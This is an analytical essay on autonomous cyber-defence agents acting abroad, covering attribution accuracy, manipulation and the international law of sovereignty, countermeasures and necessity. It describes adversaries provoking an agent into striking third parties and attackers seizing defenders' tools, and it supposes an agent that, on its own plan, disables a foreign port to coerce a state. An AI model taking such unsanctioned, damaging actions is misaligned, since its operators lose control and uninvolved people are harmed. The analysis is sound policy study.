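Software that attributes malware usually learns from samples that experts have already assigned to known groups. In *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026) tested what happens when the real attacker is not one of those groups. They used about 3,600 samples from 12 groups. With all 12 groups in the training data, their best ordinary classifier had a precision of 91%, meaning roughly that 91% of the names it gave were right. They then removed one group at a time from the training data but kept its samples in the test. Precision fell to 78% on average and to 54% in the worst case, the Gorgon Group, which analysts suspect is based in Pakistan. The classifier could only choose groups from its training data, and it assigned many of the Gorgon samples to APT28 or APT29, two groups that analysts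 link to Russia.

The researchers then built a version that could decline to answer. In its hardest test, 87% of the samples came from 60 groups it had never seen, and it declined to name anyone for 94% of those. The paper reports a precision of 92% for this test, but that is an average over groups, and it can stay high if the wrong names fall mostly on a few small groups. The other published rates imply that more than a third of the names it gave were wrong. Of every 1,000 samples, 870 came from unseen groups, and the software wrongly named somebody for 6% of them, or about 52. The remaining 130 came from known groups, and it gave a name for 70% of those, or about 91. As with the 2,000 machines, when most of the culprits are unfamiliar, even a low error rate on them produces many false accusations.

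Language models can use a wider range of evidence than malware files. In *AURA*, Rani and Shukla (2025) gave a system built on such models a library of 2,199 threat reports and tested it on 30 others, chosen so that the models would not have seen them in training. At best, the system identified the right group for 19 of the 30 reports (63%) and the right country for 26 (87%). These figures are generous, because the system had three attempts at each report and one correct answer was enough. It also worked from facts extracted from finished investigations, which an agent does not have in the first minutes of an attack.

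Other results from 2025 vary widely. In *CyLens* (2025), GPT-4o named the right threat actor 40% of the time, while a small model that the researchers had specialised for such work did so 84% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested models on 350 reports about groups they should have known from their training, and found them unreliable. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, and current ones would probably score higher.

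*The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) gives reason to doubt that the software can detect when it is likely to be wrong about an attacker's identity. WhisperGate was a destructive attack on Ukrainian government bodies in January 2022, in which the attackers posed as Polish hackers. Security companies came to agree that the GRU was behind the attack but disagreed about which part of it was responsible. A US indictment in September 2024 named Unit 29155.

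Adamov and Carlsson gave the technical traces of the attack to eight classifiers. Five chose Sandworm, the wrong GRU unit, and three of them put its probability at about 90% or higher. The other three chose the right unit, one with a probability of 92%. ChatGPT 4o also ranked Sandworm first, at 80%, and left the right unit out of its top five. It identified the right unit only after the researchers gave it intelligence reports about that unit, which came close to giving it the answer.

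All of these first answers pointed to the right state, but the test made that easy because the classifiers' training data covered only groups that the researchers regarded as Russian, and the file given to ChatGPT contained the name WhisperGate.

### Whether waiting improves the answer

The case for acting quickly is that intruders can now do a lot in little time. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 simulated attacks in which AI agents imitated five Russian, Chinese and North Korean groups while other AI agents defended the network. In one run the attacker took over a company network's entire Windows domain, the system that controls its user accounts and computers, within 84 minutes, and the defender never noticed. Where defenders detected the attack, they took between 8 minutes and more than 2 hours to do so.

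Those detection times also weaken the case for responding at machine speed. If it takes an hour to notice an attack, responding in one second rather than ten minutes saves little. Outside the laboratory, detection can take far longer. American University's *The Evolution of Cyber Attribution* notes that the SolarWinds espionage campaign ran for nine months before a security company reported it in 2020. In the simulations, network layout affected the outcome more than anything the defenders did. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded to some degree, while all ten on a military network with strictly separated segments failed or ended in stalemate.

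The same experiments suggest what an agent would learn by waiting an hour. In every run, the attackers first scanned the network and guessed passwords, whichever group they were imitating. Differences between the groups appeared only later, and only when the attacker got deep into the network. By then the agent would be too late to prevent much of the damage, and the evidence it had waited for would be false, because each attacker was following a prompt written from a public description of the group. Between 55% and 80% of the attackers' techniques matched the group's published profile. Balassone and colleagues argue that an analyst could plausibly mistake such an attack for one by the real group, although they did not test this on analysts. Their attackers also used no custom malware or encrypted control channels, which might have given an analyst more evidence.

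Taking more time helped investigators identify the attacker in Solar Sunrise, Olympic Destroyer and the Turla case, but they spent that time on different things. Kaspersky exposed the forged header in Olympic Destroyer by comparing files, and current AI models could probably do much of that work in minutes. Faster analysis would not have produced the evidence needed in the other two cases any sooner. In Solar Sunrise, investigators had to obtain a wiretap and a university's records, and in the Turla case they had to find and examine more victims.

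Defenders can therefore best use a few minutes to find out whose machine it is, since a hosting company may be able to say who rents a server. They will rarely learn in that time which state is responsible. They can do some of the work of identifying the attacker beforehand. Yamaguchi points out that attacks take longer than they appear to, because the attacker first has to scout the target, deliver malware and set up relays. Investigators who follow a group for months may recognise a command server when the group reuses it. An agent with access to their findings could draw on those months of work within a second. It would still need to check that the server had not changed hands, and the Turla case shows that even a server that has not changed hands may have a second user.

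### Provoking a response against a third party

An adversary who knows that a defender strikes back automatically can try to turn the response on somebody else. The adversary can do this without access to the agent, by producing traffic that the agent treats as an attack and that appears to come from the intended victim. It could hijack one of the victim's machines and attack through it, or forge the sender's address if the agent doesn't check for a two-way exchange. It could also imitate a group whose servers the agent already has on a list. Turla controlled another state's command servers, which would suit such a plan well, although nothing suggests that it wanted to provoke anyone.

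The adversary benefits because the defender does the damage and takes the blame. In the hospital example, an attacker who wanted to divide A from its ally might pick a router in B because many people there depend on it. No such case is publicly known, which is unsurprising given that no autonomous response abroad has been confirmed.

A low error rate in testing gives little assurance that an agent will resist provocation. A 5% false-alarm rate applies only to the kind of machines tested, whereas an adversary looks for machines that the agent will misjudge. The adversary can also try repeatedly. If it uses 100 relays, each with an independent 5% chance of triggering a response, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%.

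An intruder might also take over the defence. In 8 of the 10 attacks on the company network, Balassone and colleagues saw the attackers seize Velociraptor, the tool that the defenders used to manage their computers, and send their own commands through it. Velociraptor reached only machines inside that network, but an intruder who seized a system that could act abroad could attack foreign machines from state A's equipment. Investigators in the host state would correctly trace the attack to that equipment, even though the intruder was controlling it.

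## When a defensive action violates another state's sovereignty

Even if state A's agent picks the correct machine, A may have no right to act on it, because the machine is on another state's territory. Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there, whoever owns them. Most governments that have published a view accept that a cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty, but they disagree about how much it has to do to count as a violation.

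No treaty settles when a defensive action violates another state's sovereignty, so the dispute is about customary international law, which arises when states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. There is little evidence of either the practice or the belief. Governments keep most of their operations secret, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have published positions on international law in cyberspace. The European Union put the number at over 100 in July 2026, at a meeting of the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026), but that includes states that have only joined a regional position.

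### The Tallinn Manual and its two tests

Lawyers often start from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which nineteen experts in international law published in 2017 as part of a project led by the research centre CCDCOE. The first edition, from 2013, covered the gravest cyber operations, those that amount to force or take place in war. The second added everyday incidents that fall short of that. The manual does not bind any state, and according to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page, it represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the centre or any government.

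A third edition of the Tallinn Manual is under way. CCDCOE has invited experts around the world to suggest changes that reflect current state practice, and the University of Reading announced that Michael Schmitt, who directed the second edition, would also direct the third. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reported that two of its staff had contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The new edition does not appear to have been published by early December 2026, so the current edition is still the 2017 one, which predates most national positions.

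The Manual has two tests for a violation of sovereignty. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (Schmitt, 2020) applies both to autonomous software. One test concerns effects on the host state's territory. Physical damage or injury there counts as a violation unless it is trivial. On what Schmitt calls the prevailing view, an operation also violates sovereignty if it causes a permanent loss of function in the target or in systems that rely on it, or if it forces somebody to repair or replace components. His example is a 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which affected 35,000 computers and forced the company to replace hard drives.

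The experts disagreed about whether milder operations violate sovereignty, such as those that make a system behave differently, delete data without breaking anything, plant malware, or take down a service temporarily but on a large scale.

The other test concerns functions that only a state may perform or authorise, such as collecting taxes, holding elections and enforcing the law. Interfering with such a function, or performing it in the state's place, violates sovereignty even if it causes no harm. One of Schmitt's examples is police software that resembles a defensive agent. It activates when it detects a crime, then breaks into the criminals' equipment to disable it or collect evidence. Sending it into another country without that state's consent is a violation, because only that state may police its territory. Kenny notes that the Manual reaches the same conclusion about police who attack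 command servers abroad.

Under this second test, the result depends on who runs the agent. If A's police use it to delete malware from the router in B, they are doing police work on B's territory, which is a violation even if the router still works afterwards. If A's armed forces or its civilian cyber agency send the same command to stop an attack on hospitals, it is less certain that this is a violation, because stopping an attack is not obviously law enforcement.

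### Where states draw the line

France has published one of the broadest rules. In a 2019 document, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, its armed forces ministry said that a state breaches French sovereignty by any cyberattack on French systems, or by "any effects produced on French territory by digital means". Kenny, drawing on the legal scholar Russell Buchan, stresses the "or", which creates two separate ways to breach sovereignty. The first requires a "cyberattack", which the document defines as a deliberate offensive or malicious action intended to damage the availability, integrity or confidentiality of data or systems. The damage need not occur. The second requires an effect, and the text does not mention intent. Kenny thinks the second covers only a state's own organs, but the full sentence also lists people acting on a state's instructions, so it seems to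 cover a contractor too.

Read literally, the French text might even cover some defences that operate only inside the defender's own state. If A's firewall blocks a hosting company in France, the company loses its customers in A, which is arguably an effect on French territory. Schmitt treats such measures as lawful because they take place in the defender's own state. Most governments probably agree, although this reasoning is somewhat at odds with his own view that the territorial test depends on where the effects occur.

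The African Union's common position, adopted in January 2024, is similarly strict. It holds that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful, however little harm it causes. This is the strictest rule for an agent that enters machines to repair them. But the African Group told the UN meeting in July 2026 that each state remains free to set out its own legal position, and South Africa said its own was still developing.

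Commentators usually place China in the same group, though on less evidence. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, adds a principle of "digital sovereignty", under which each country may choose its own AI technologies and suppliers. The ministry's summary of the paper gives no threshold at which an operation becomes a violation.

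Germany and Canada accept the rule but exclude small effects. Germany largely endorsed the Manual's version in 2021. In its view, negligible physical effects and functional impairments below a certain level do not violate territorial sovereignty "taken by themselves" (quoted in Kenny). Canada also excluded negligible effects in its 2022 statement, and it considers how far a disruption reaches and how severe it is. Neither country has set a numerical threshold.

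The United Kingdom rejects the rule. In 2018 its Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, accepted that sovereignty is fundamental to the international order but was not persuaded that it creates a specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the existing ban on intervention. He concluded that "there is no such rule as a matter of current international law." Intervention means coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide freely, such as its elections or foreign policy, and very few defensive actions do that.

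Britain seems not to have changed its position since. The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) accepts that international law applies to conduct in cyberspace on the same basis as to other conduct. At the July 2026 meeting, the British delegate listed the subjects on which the UK had published detailed views, including intervention, countermeasures and the use of force, but did not list sovereignty.

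Some US military lawyers have argued along the same lines. In 2017 Gary Corn, then the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, and Robert Taylor, a former Defense Department lawyer, described sovereignty as a principle that underlies binding rules, such as the bans on force and intervention, rather than as a rule that a state can break directly. They argued that states have developed different rules for airspace, the sea and outer space, but not yet for cyberspace. According to Schmitt, the Defense Department's general counsel expressed some sympathy with the British position in 2020. In a statement to the UN the following year, however, the United States said that a remote operation on a foreign computer is not automatically unlawful, but that some such operations could be, even without force or coercion.

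Schmitt considers the case for treating sovereignty as a rule stronger, and cites treaties, state practice and court decisions in support. He directed the Manual, so he is not neutral, but governments have mostly moved towards his view. NATO's 2020 doctrine for cyber operations treats sovereignty as a rule, with a British reservation. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a CCDCOE survey of allies' positions in early 2026. By then, 27 of the 32 allies had a position, ten of them only through a joint EU declaration. Most allies treat sovereignty as a rule. They would probably regard substantial harm as a breach and negligible effects as lawful, and would judge everything in between case by case. The UK remains the exception, with some support from the United States.

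Governments outside NATO are also publishing more on the subject. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports Thailand's July 2025 position that sovereignty applies in full and that an operation can be unlawful without amounting to force. At the July 2026 meeting, Costa Rica said that physical damage, loss of function and interference with governmental functions, the Manual's main categories, can matter legally. Israel warned against assuming that rules made for the physical world also apply to data, which can cross several jurisdictions instantly.

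The details remain unsettled. At the same meeting, France, Germany and Canada joined a statement by 33 states that put sovereignty first among the areas where important questions about applying the law remain open. All three also spoke separately, and none restated or revised its threshold.

### Four actions in the hospital example

The table applies these positions to four things A's agent might do, assuming neither B nor C has consented. The answers are interpretations, since no international court is known to have ruled on a comparable case. They also leave out the governmental-functions test, which can change several of them.

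| Action | Manual's territorial test | France and the African Union | Germany and Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the router in B | No violation | Probably no violation | No violation | No violation |
| Delete the malware from it | Experts split | Violation | Probably no violation | No violation |
| Disable the rented server in C | Violation if the loss is lasting, otherwise disputed | Violation | Depends on severity | No violation unless coercive |
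| Cause an accidental outage at a neighbouring customer | Depends on the damage, as for the server | Violation for France, less clear for the African Union | Depends on severity | No violation |

To scan the router, the agent sends it a few messages and notes which services answer, without entering the machine or disrupting it. But to confirm which server is controlling the attack, A may need the router's records. Logging in to read them is unauthorised access, which breaks the African Union's rule. It also compromises confidentiality, which is enough for France to consider it a violation of sovereignty. Germany and Canada would probably see no harmful effect. Schmitt adds that states do not generally treat spying as unlawful in itself. If A's police read the records as evidence, though, they are again doing police work in B.

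The positions differ most on deleting the malware. The agent changes data on a privately owned machine without permission, but the owner benefits. The French text makes no exception for beneficial effects. Under a minimum-effects rule, a successful deletion is probably lawful but one that ruins the router may not be, so the agent would have to determine how the router will react before it acts.

The person renting the server in C may well be a criminal, but that doesn't affect whether disabling it violates sovereignty, because the sovereignty belongs to C. The method used does matter. Flooding the server with traffic takes it offline only while the flood lasts, and the Manual records disagreement over whether such temporary effects violate sovereignty. Wiping the server destroys its data for good, but the hosting company could start a new virtual server within minutes without touching any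 hardware. It is unclear whether that counts as a "permanent" loss of function, and a test that treats the need for physical repair as clear evidence of a violation is little help with rented virtual machines.

If the neighbouring customer is a dental practice whose appointment system goes down for ten minutes, that is unlikely to be a violation under the Manual's test or the German and Canadian ones. The same outage at C's tax office may interfere with a governmental function, and that kind of violation requires no particular level of harm. The result is less clear under the African Union's rule than under France's, because the African Union's rule concerns access and the agent never entered the neighbour's machine.

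The British column contains almost no violations because A is not trying to change any policy of B or C. This gives A the most freedom, but it would leave A little basis for complaint if another state's agent did the same to a server in A. Kenny cites a difficulty that Jeffrey Biller and Schmitt raised: in 2018 the UK accused Russia's military intelligence service of cyberattacks "in flagrant violation of international law" without an obvious rule to cite.

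### France's own operations

Kenny argues that France breaks the rule it asserts. The gendarmerie announced the Retadup clean-up on 28 August 2019, twelve days before the armed forces ministry published its position. France also took part in the 2021 Emotet takedown. Kenny's third case is an investigation rather than a defensive action. In 2020 the gendarmerie broke into a server in France belonging to EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, and used it to send an update to more than 60,000 devices in at least 120 states. The update copied users' messages before they were encrypted. Kenny found no sign that the states concerned had consented to any of the three operations, and concludes that each one breached sovereignty as France defines it, by both routes.

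The first route may not apply to the two clean-ups. It requires an offensive or malicious action intended to cause damage, and police who remove a worm could reasonably argue that they are repairing the computer. The infected computers also initiated contact with the French server. Neither point is a defence under the second route, because the server's reply did produce an effect abroad.

France could also point out that, under its document, it assesses the gravity of a breach case by case before deciding how to respond. It may therefore regard a harmless clean-up as a breach that no sensible government would pursue, though the operations would still be unlawful. The document also leaves open a plea of necessity against a serious and imminent danger to a vital interest, but that plea would be hard to apply to a clean-up that investigators had time to plan.

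No state is publicly known to have protested about the clean-ups. This might suggest that governments don't regard them as violations, but many may never have learned which computers were affected, and Brazil told the July 2026 meeting that a failure to protest does not amount to acceptance. Kenny acknowledges that frequent violations do not necessarily abolish a rule, as the International Court of Justice held in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States. But these objections don't refute his central point, which is that either France breached the sovereignty of dozens of states or its rule is narrower than its wording.

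His remedy is less convincing. He wants states to agree on a minimum level of effect, somewhere between the French and British positions. That would protect a clean-up by a military or civilian cyber agency, but all three of his cases were police operations. The ban on policing another state's territory applies even when no harm is done. Kenny notes that states which follow the Manual would probably have to condemn the operations too. Germany and the Netherlands, which both treat sovereignty as a rule, took part in the Emotet operation alongside France. States would also have to change the second test to make police clean-ups lawful without consent.

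### Whether autonomy changes the answer

Schmitt concludes that autonomy has little bearing on the law. People build the software and decide to use it, so a state cannot escape the rules by pointing out that nobody chose the particular action. The software's consequences are harder to predict, so the rules are harder to apply with confidence, but he regards this as a problem of fact rather than law.

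In his view, a state can violate another's sovereignty by accident. He imagines software that maps a foreign network for intelligence purposes and unexpectedly damages it. The state intended only to spy, which would generally have been lawful, but he considers the damage a violation. In another example, an operation against state B spills over and permanently disables equipment in state C. He considers this a violation too, even if the acting state reasonably believed that nothing would spill over.

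The UN's International Law Commission, which drafted the standard rules on state responsibility, found no general requirement of intent. Whether intent matters depends on the rule that the state is supposed to have broken, and Schmitt thinks the rule on sovereignty does not require it. He also argues that excusing honest mistakes would be unfair, because the victim would have no claim to reparation, and that the less control a state keeps over its software, the stronger the case for making it bear the risk. He acknowledges that the law on mistakes is unsettled. The French text only partly supports him, since intent matters for the first route and apparently not for the second. But his reading is the more plausible one for a rule about effects on territory, and a state that deploys an agent abroad should assume that accidental effects count as violations.

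Intervention, by contrast, requires an intent to coerce. Schmitt accepts that unexpected harm from autonomous software is not intervention, even if it deprives the host state of a choice. If sovereignty is also not a separate rule, as Britain holds, an agent's accident abroad would violate neither sovereignty nor the ban on intervention, however much damage it did. Severe damage might still raise questions under the ban on force.

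The same requirement leaves a gap in Schmitt's conclusion. Suppose A tells its agent to stop the attack on the hospitals by any effective means, and the agent works out that C's government will shut down the server if the agent first disables C's main port. The agent would be disabling the port to coerce C, but no person in A intended that. The harm doesn't fit Schmitt's category of unexpected harm very well, because the agent planned it as a way to stop the attack. Lawyers would have to decide whether the agent's purpose counts as the state's. Schmitt was writing in 2020, when software that could form such a plan was a more remote prospect.

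Effects are also harder to judge when an agent repeats a small action thousands of times. Suppose it deletes malware from 10,000 routers in B and 1% of them fail, so that a hundred households lose their connection for a day or so. Each outage might be negligible, but a government might well not see the hundred together that way. Germany's phrase "taken by themselves" leaves room for adding up such effects but doesn't indicate how.

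A minimum-effects rule is also hard to build into software, because the agent would have to predict the scale and severity of an effect and compare it with a threshold that no government has specified. The African Union's rule is much easier to follow. An agent has to establish only which state the machine is in and that the state has agreed, and it doesn't act on the machine if it can't establish both.

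## Legal grounds for acting: consent, countermeasures and necessity

An action that violates another state's sovereignty can still be lawful if the acting state has a recognised ground for it. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility list six such grounds. Consent, countermeasures and necessity are the most likely to help a state whose defensive agent acts abroad. In the hospital example, state A needs none of them to block the router's address at its own border. If the British view of sovereignty is right, A would rarely need one to act on the router or the server either.

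Self-defence is another legal ground, but it requires an armed attack. Stroppa found in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* that no state or international organisation had yet described a cyber operation as an armed attack. One that killed hospital patients might qualify, but governments disagree about whether the victim state may act on the territory of a state that bears no responsibility for the attack.

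### Consent

Consent is the safest ground. Under Article 20 of the Commission's articles, a state that validly agrees to an act can't treat it as a wrong against itself, as long as the act stays within the limits of the agreement. According to the Commission's commentary, a state can agree before or during the act, but if it agrees only afterwards, it merely gives up its claim.

Consent has to come from the host state, through an official with authority to give it under that state's own arrangements. The owner of the router in B can't consent for B, and the company that rents out the server in C can't consent for C. Their permission may help A under local hacking laws, but the sovereignty at stake belongs to B and C. Even a duty officer at B's cyber security agency may lack the authority to consent.

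A phone call between the right people could be enough to obtain consent, but finding them takes longer than the few seconds an agent would allow. A group of governmental experts at the UN agreed in 2021 that a state under attack should notify the state that the activity is coming from, which should acknowledge receipt. The passage, as quoted in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann, 2023), contains no deadline. Acknowledging a notification also does not amount to consenting to a foreign operation.

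An agent can therefore rely on consent only if A obtained it from B before the attack. The PlugX clean-up is the nearest precedent, but the countries that took part agreed to known commands against one known piece of malware. B would have to agree to action against malware that nobody has seen yet.

A standing agreement could reduce that uncertainty. It might let A's agent delete malware from home routers on listed networks but forbid it to disable the routers. It might also require A to report each action within an hour, and expire after a year. An ally such as B might accept those terms. C has less reason to accept them, and might prefer to offer a contact point that can quickly get a hosting company to suspend a server.

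State B's consent covers only the wrong to State B. If the router also serves a village in a third state, State A needs a separate legal ground for cutting the village off.

### Countermeasures

Without consent, A might try to justify its action as a countermeasure, a response to another state's wrong. Rules 20 to 25 of the Tallinn Manual cover countermeasures. In *Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, a joint report by European and Chinese lawyers, Chen, Coco and colleagues (2024) review the conditions for countermeasures and agree on most of them.

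State A can take countermeasures only after it has suffered an internationally wrongful act, and can't use them to prevent one, however imminent. If A honestly but wrongly believes that such an act has occurred, its response is still unlawful. *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) notes suggestions that good faith might reduce A's responsibility, but it would not remove it.

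The wrongful act must also be attributable to a state. In the hospital example, nobody knows who operates the server in C, so A does not meet this condition.

Suppose, though, that A had reliable intelligence that the armed forces of state D were running the attack. A could then take countermeasures against D, such as disabling a server there or, outside cyberspace, withholding payments it owes to D. But the machines that A's agent can reach are in B and C. A countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state responsible for the original wrong. If the agent wipes the server in C, A breaches an obligation to C that D's misconduct doesn't excuse.

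Chen and colleagues consider almost exactly this case, a hijacked server in a third country. They agree that the victim may take countermeasures against the host state only if that state has itself committed a wrong, for instance by knowingly tolerating the attack. In the first seconds of an attack, the host state probably doesn't know that anything is happening. A strike on an uninvolved host will therefore usually not qualify as a countermeasure, even when the victim has correctly identified the attacker.

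The law tolerates some indirect harm to others, such as when suspending a trade agreement bankrupts companies, an example from Chen and colleagues. Under Rule 25 of the Manual, however, countermeasures must not violate the legal rights of third states. If A disabled a server in D and a shop in C lost its supplier, that harm would probably count as incidental. If A's command also spread to machines in C and broke them, A would have to stop and make reparation, and C could take countermeasures against A.

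The other conditions apply even to a response aimed at machines in D, and several are awkward for an agent.

One obstacle to justifying a cyber response as a countermeasure is its purpose. Article 49 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility permits countermeasures only "in order to induce" the responsible state to meet its obligations. Disabling an attacker's server stops the attack without persuading the state to change its conduct. Dias argues that "induce" can include securing the result directly, and she notes that several governments used similar wording when they commented on the articles. If she is wrong, most active responses fall outside the law of countermeasures, because a defensive agent works by stopping attacks rather than by pressuring governments.

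Proportionality, in Rule 23, compares the response with the injury that A has suffered, rather than with what A needs to do to end the attack. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) point out in *The Plea of Necessity* that a state may therefore have no right to stop an attack that it is able to stop, because its response would do too much damage. Proportionality is harder to show when the response is fast. If an agent responds after two seconds, the attack may have damaged only six computers so far, and A would have to justify the response mainly by the gravity of what D was attempting.

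Courts accept that proportionality can only be judged approximately, but they still enforce it. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was not a lawful countermeasure against Hungary because it was disproportionate.

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, would give a state some leeway on proportionality if it had taken precautions with its agent. The state would have to map the adversary's network before any attack, use more than one system so that one can monitor another, help repair damage (including in third states), and regularly review the agent's performance. He acknowledges that a binding duty to do all this is partly a proposal for what the law should be. The precautions are sensible in any case, but promising to repair C's server would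 not give A the legal ground it lacks for attacking that server.

Countermeasures must also be reversible as far as possible. This favours flooding a server with traffic over wiping it, although flooding may do more harm to neighbouring systems.

Under Article 52, A must call on D to stop and make reparation, notify D that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. The exception for urgent cases removes only the notification and the offer. Chen and colleagues agree that A must still call on D to stop, and the Chinese members would require A to try to negotiate or otherwise settle the dispute even in an emergency.

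A demand is meant to give D a chance to comply. Software could send one in a fraction of a second, but D would have no real chance to comply if it arrived one second before the strike. Stroppa concludes that an agent might not be entitled to respond immediately, even in an emergency, unless its state has already made the demand. A could have made it earlier if D's attacks had been going on for weeks.

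Some of these conditions may not bind every state. Dias reports that the United States, commenting on the draft articles, accepted necessity and proportionality but called the other conditions' status as customary law "far from clear". Brazil has questioned whether the Commission's work on countermeasures went beyond existing law. China once strongly opposed applying countermeasures in cyberspace and now, according to Chen and colleagues, typically stays silent on the issue.

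### Necessity

A state can plead necessity to excuse breaking an obligation when doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The plea doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong. The peril could be a flood or an attack by unknown criminals, and the state that bears the consequences may have had nothing to do with it, so necessity is the only one of the three grounds that could plausibly cover the server in C without C's agreement.

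In a statement that the UN published in 2021, Norway applied necessity to the example of a harmful operation that uses infrastructure in a third country. It said that the injured state may, under certain conditions, destroy or disrupt the operation "even if this violates the territorial sovereignty of the third State". Norway added that the injured state does not have to attribute the operation to any particular state. An attack by criminals probably qualifies too, because Norway described necessity as covering perils of any kind. However, its example refers to an "internationally wrongful" operation, which normally means that a state is behind it.

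Sweden was more cautious in July 2022. It accepted that necessity applies in cyberspace but said it will "only rarely be available to excuse non-performance of an obligation", the same words the Commission uses in its commentary. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Japan also accept the plea in principle, and Japan relies on it for its new active cyber defence programme.

Article 25 of the Commission's articles sets out the conditions, and A would have to meet all of them.

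Hospitals easily meet the essential-interest test for necessity. Arimatsu and Schmitt consider the availability of healthcare undoubtedly essential, and Germany says the same of protecting citizens from serious physical harm. Arimatsu and Schmitt treat a government's "critical infrastructure" label as useful evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter because the test is objective and depends on the circumstances. A port may be essential to an island that imports its food by sea and much less so to a country with good roads.

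A state can plead necessity only when an essential interest faces a grave and imminent peril. The Tallinn Manual's experts took "grave" to mean a threat that would destroy the interest or make it largely dysfunctional. A destructive attack on hospitals across the country would probably meet that test, but one that took down a single clinic's booking system would not. In the example, the attack is already under way, so the peril is more than imminent. The International Law Commission's commentary describes necessity as applying to perils that have not yet occurred, but the Manual's experts, like Arimatsu and Schmitt, sensibly reject the idea that a state loses the plea once the damage starts.

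Most pleas of necessity fail the requirement that the act be the only way to avert the danger. A state can't rely on necessity if it has a lawful alternative, even one that costs more or is less convenient. In the Danube case, Hungary had stopped building the dams because of the risk to its environment, and the court was not persuaded that stopping was its only option. Lahmann lists similar failures before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and before arbitrators who heard claims about Argentina's financial crisis.

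This largely rules out acting on the router in B. Blocking the router's address at A's own border closes the same path as disabling the router, without acting on B's territory. B is also an ally that may be willing and able to act. Arimatsu and Schmitt conclude that a victim is not permitted to act alone in that situation, even if its own technology is better.

The server in C is different because disabling it would cut off all the relays at once, which blocking can't do. A would still have to show that isolating the hospitals' computers was not enough. Having to work on paper for a day wouldn't make isolation inadequate, but isolation might endanger patients whose treatment depends on connected systems, in which case it would hardly protect them. A would also have to show that C could not act in time. If the malware inside the hospitals keeps running without instructions, disabling the server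 may not protect anyone. There is no agreed figure for how likely a response must be to succeed, but Arimatsu and Schmitt would ask what a reasonable state would have done in the same circumstances.

Some lawyers consider the "only way" condition too strict. Lahmann cites Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel, who argue that judges who know how a crisis ended will nearly always find something else the state could have done. He thinks their criticism applies best to economic crises, which call for many measures at once, whereas a cyberattack usually has a single source that a defender can at least in principle identify. (A botnet with hundreds of relays fits that description less well.) But he agrees that hindsight is a problem, because a state under cyberattack has so little time to plan.

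His solution is an emergency plan that the state draws up in advance. It would begin with measures on the state's own networks, such as disconnecting systems, patching them and restoring backups. The state would normally notify the host state before doing anything intrusive, unless it had good reason to think notice would be futile or make matters worse. A state that had followed such a plan would get the benefit of the doubt, even if later analysis showed that a milder step would have worked.

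**No serious harm to the host's essential interests.** Arimatsu and Schmitt state that the plea of necessity fails if the response would seriously impair an essential interest of another state, even if the threat to the victim is far greater. This condition is met if the server in C shares hardware with a dental practice, but if it shares hardware with C's ambulance service, A may not act, however many of its own hospitals are failing. A probably can't tell from outside who shares the hardware.

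Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, doubts that this condition is firmly part of customary law. In the older cases that the Commission cited, governments rarely weighed the other side's interests. The Tallinn Manual includes the condition in its commentary on Rule 26, which covers necessity, but not in the rule itself. Schaller worries that this uncertainty makes it easier for states to act without considering what they might do to others, and he does not argue for dropping the condition.

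A state can't plead necessity if the obligation it breached excludes that plea, or to excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law. The Manual's experts disagreed about whether necessity can ever justify using force. Schaller says it can't, and France limits the plea to peaceful measures. This matters for the server in C if permanently disabling it would amount to force, which some of the experts thought possible.

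A state can't plead necessity if it contributed substantially to the peril. Suppose A's hospitals had left a well-known flaw unpatched for two years. According to the Tallinn Manual, a mere failure to protect one's own systems doesn't bar the plea. Lahmann finds the reasons for this unclear, since the UN General Assembly called on states to protect critical information systems as early as 2004 and governments have repeatedly endorsed such protection since. In his view, complete negligence should rule out the plea if it caused the peril. Lesser failings would be one factor, with allowance for what a poorer state can afford.

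Lahmann's reading fits Article 25 better, since the article makes no exception for bad security. It would also give governments a reason to secure their hospitals' computers before buying an agent that can strike abroad. But it would be hard to apply because many hospitals are private, so a court would have to consider both what the government had required of them and what they had neglected.

### The risk of abuse

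Schaller mainly objects that necessity allows a state to violate the rights of others who have done nothing wrong, which makes it an attractive pretext. Cyberattacks are frequent and fast, and their sources are hard to identify. He expects misunderstandings and escalation if states regularly plead necessity for breaking into foreign systems.

He particularly criticises the Manual's test for an imminent peril, under which a state may act when its last window of opportunity to prevent the harm is about to close. A state could claim this about harm that is still far off. The victim often can't tell whether malicious code in a network is there only to spy or is the first step in a destructive attack. Arimatsu and Schmitt accept the test, relying on a remark in the Danube judgment that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain enough. The disagreement doesn't affect the hospital example,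 where the damage has begun, but it would matter a great deal for an agent that disabled suspected command servers before anyone had used them.

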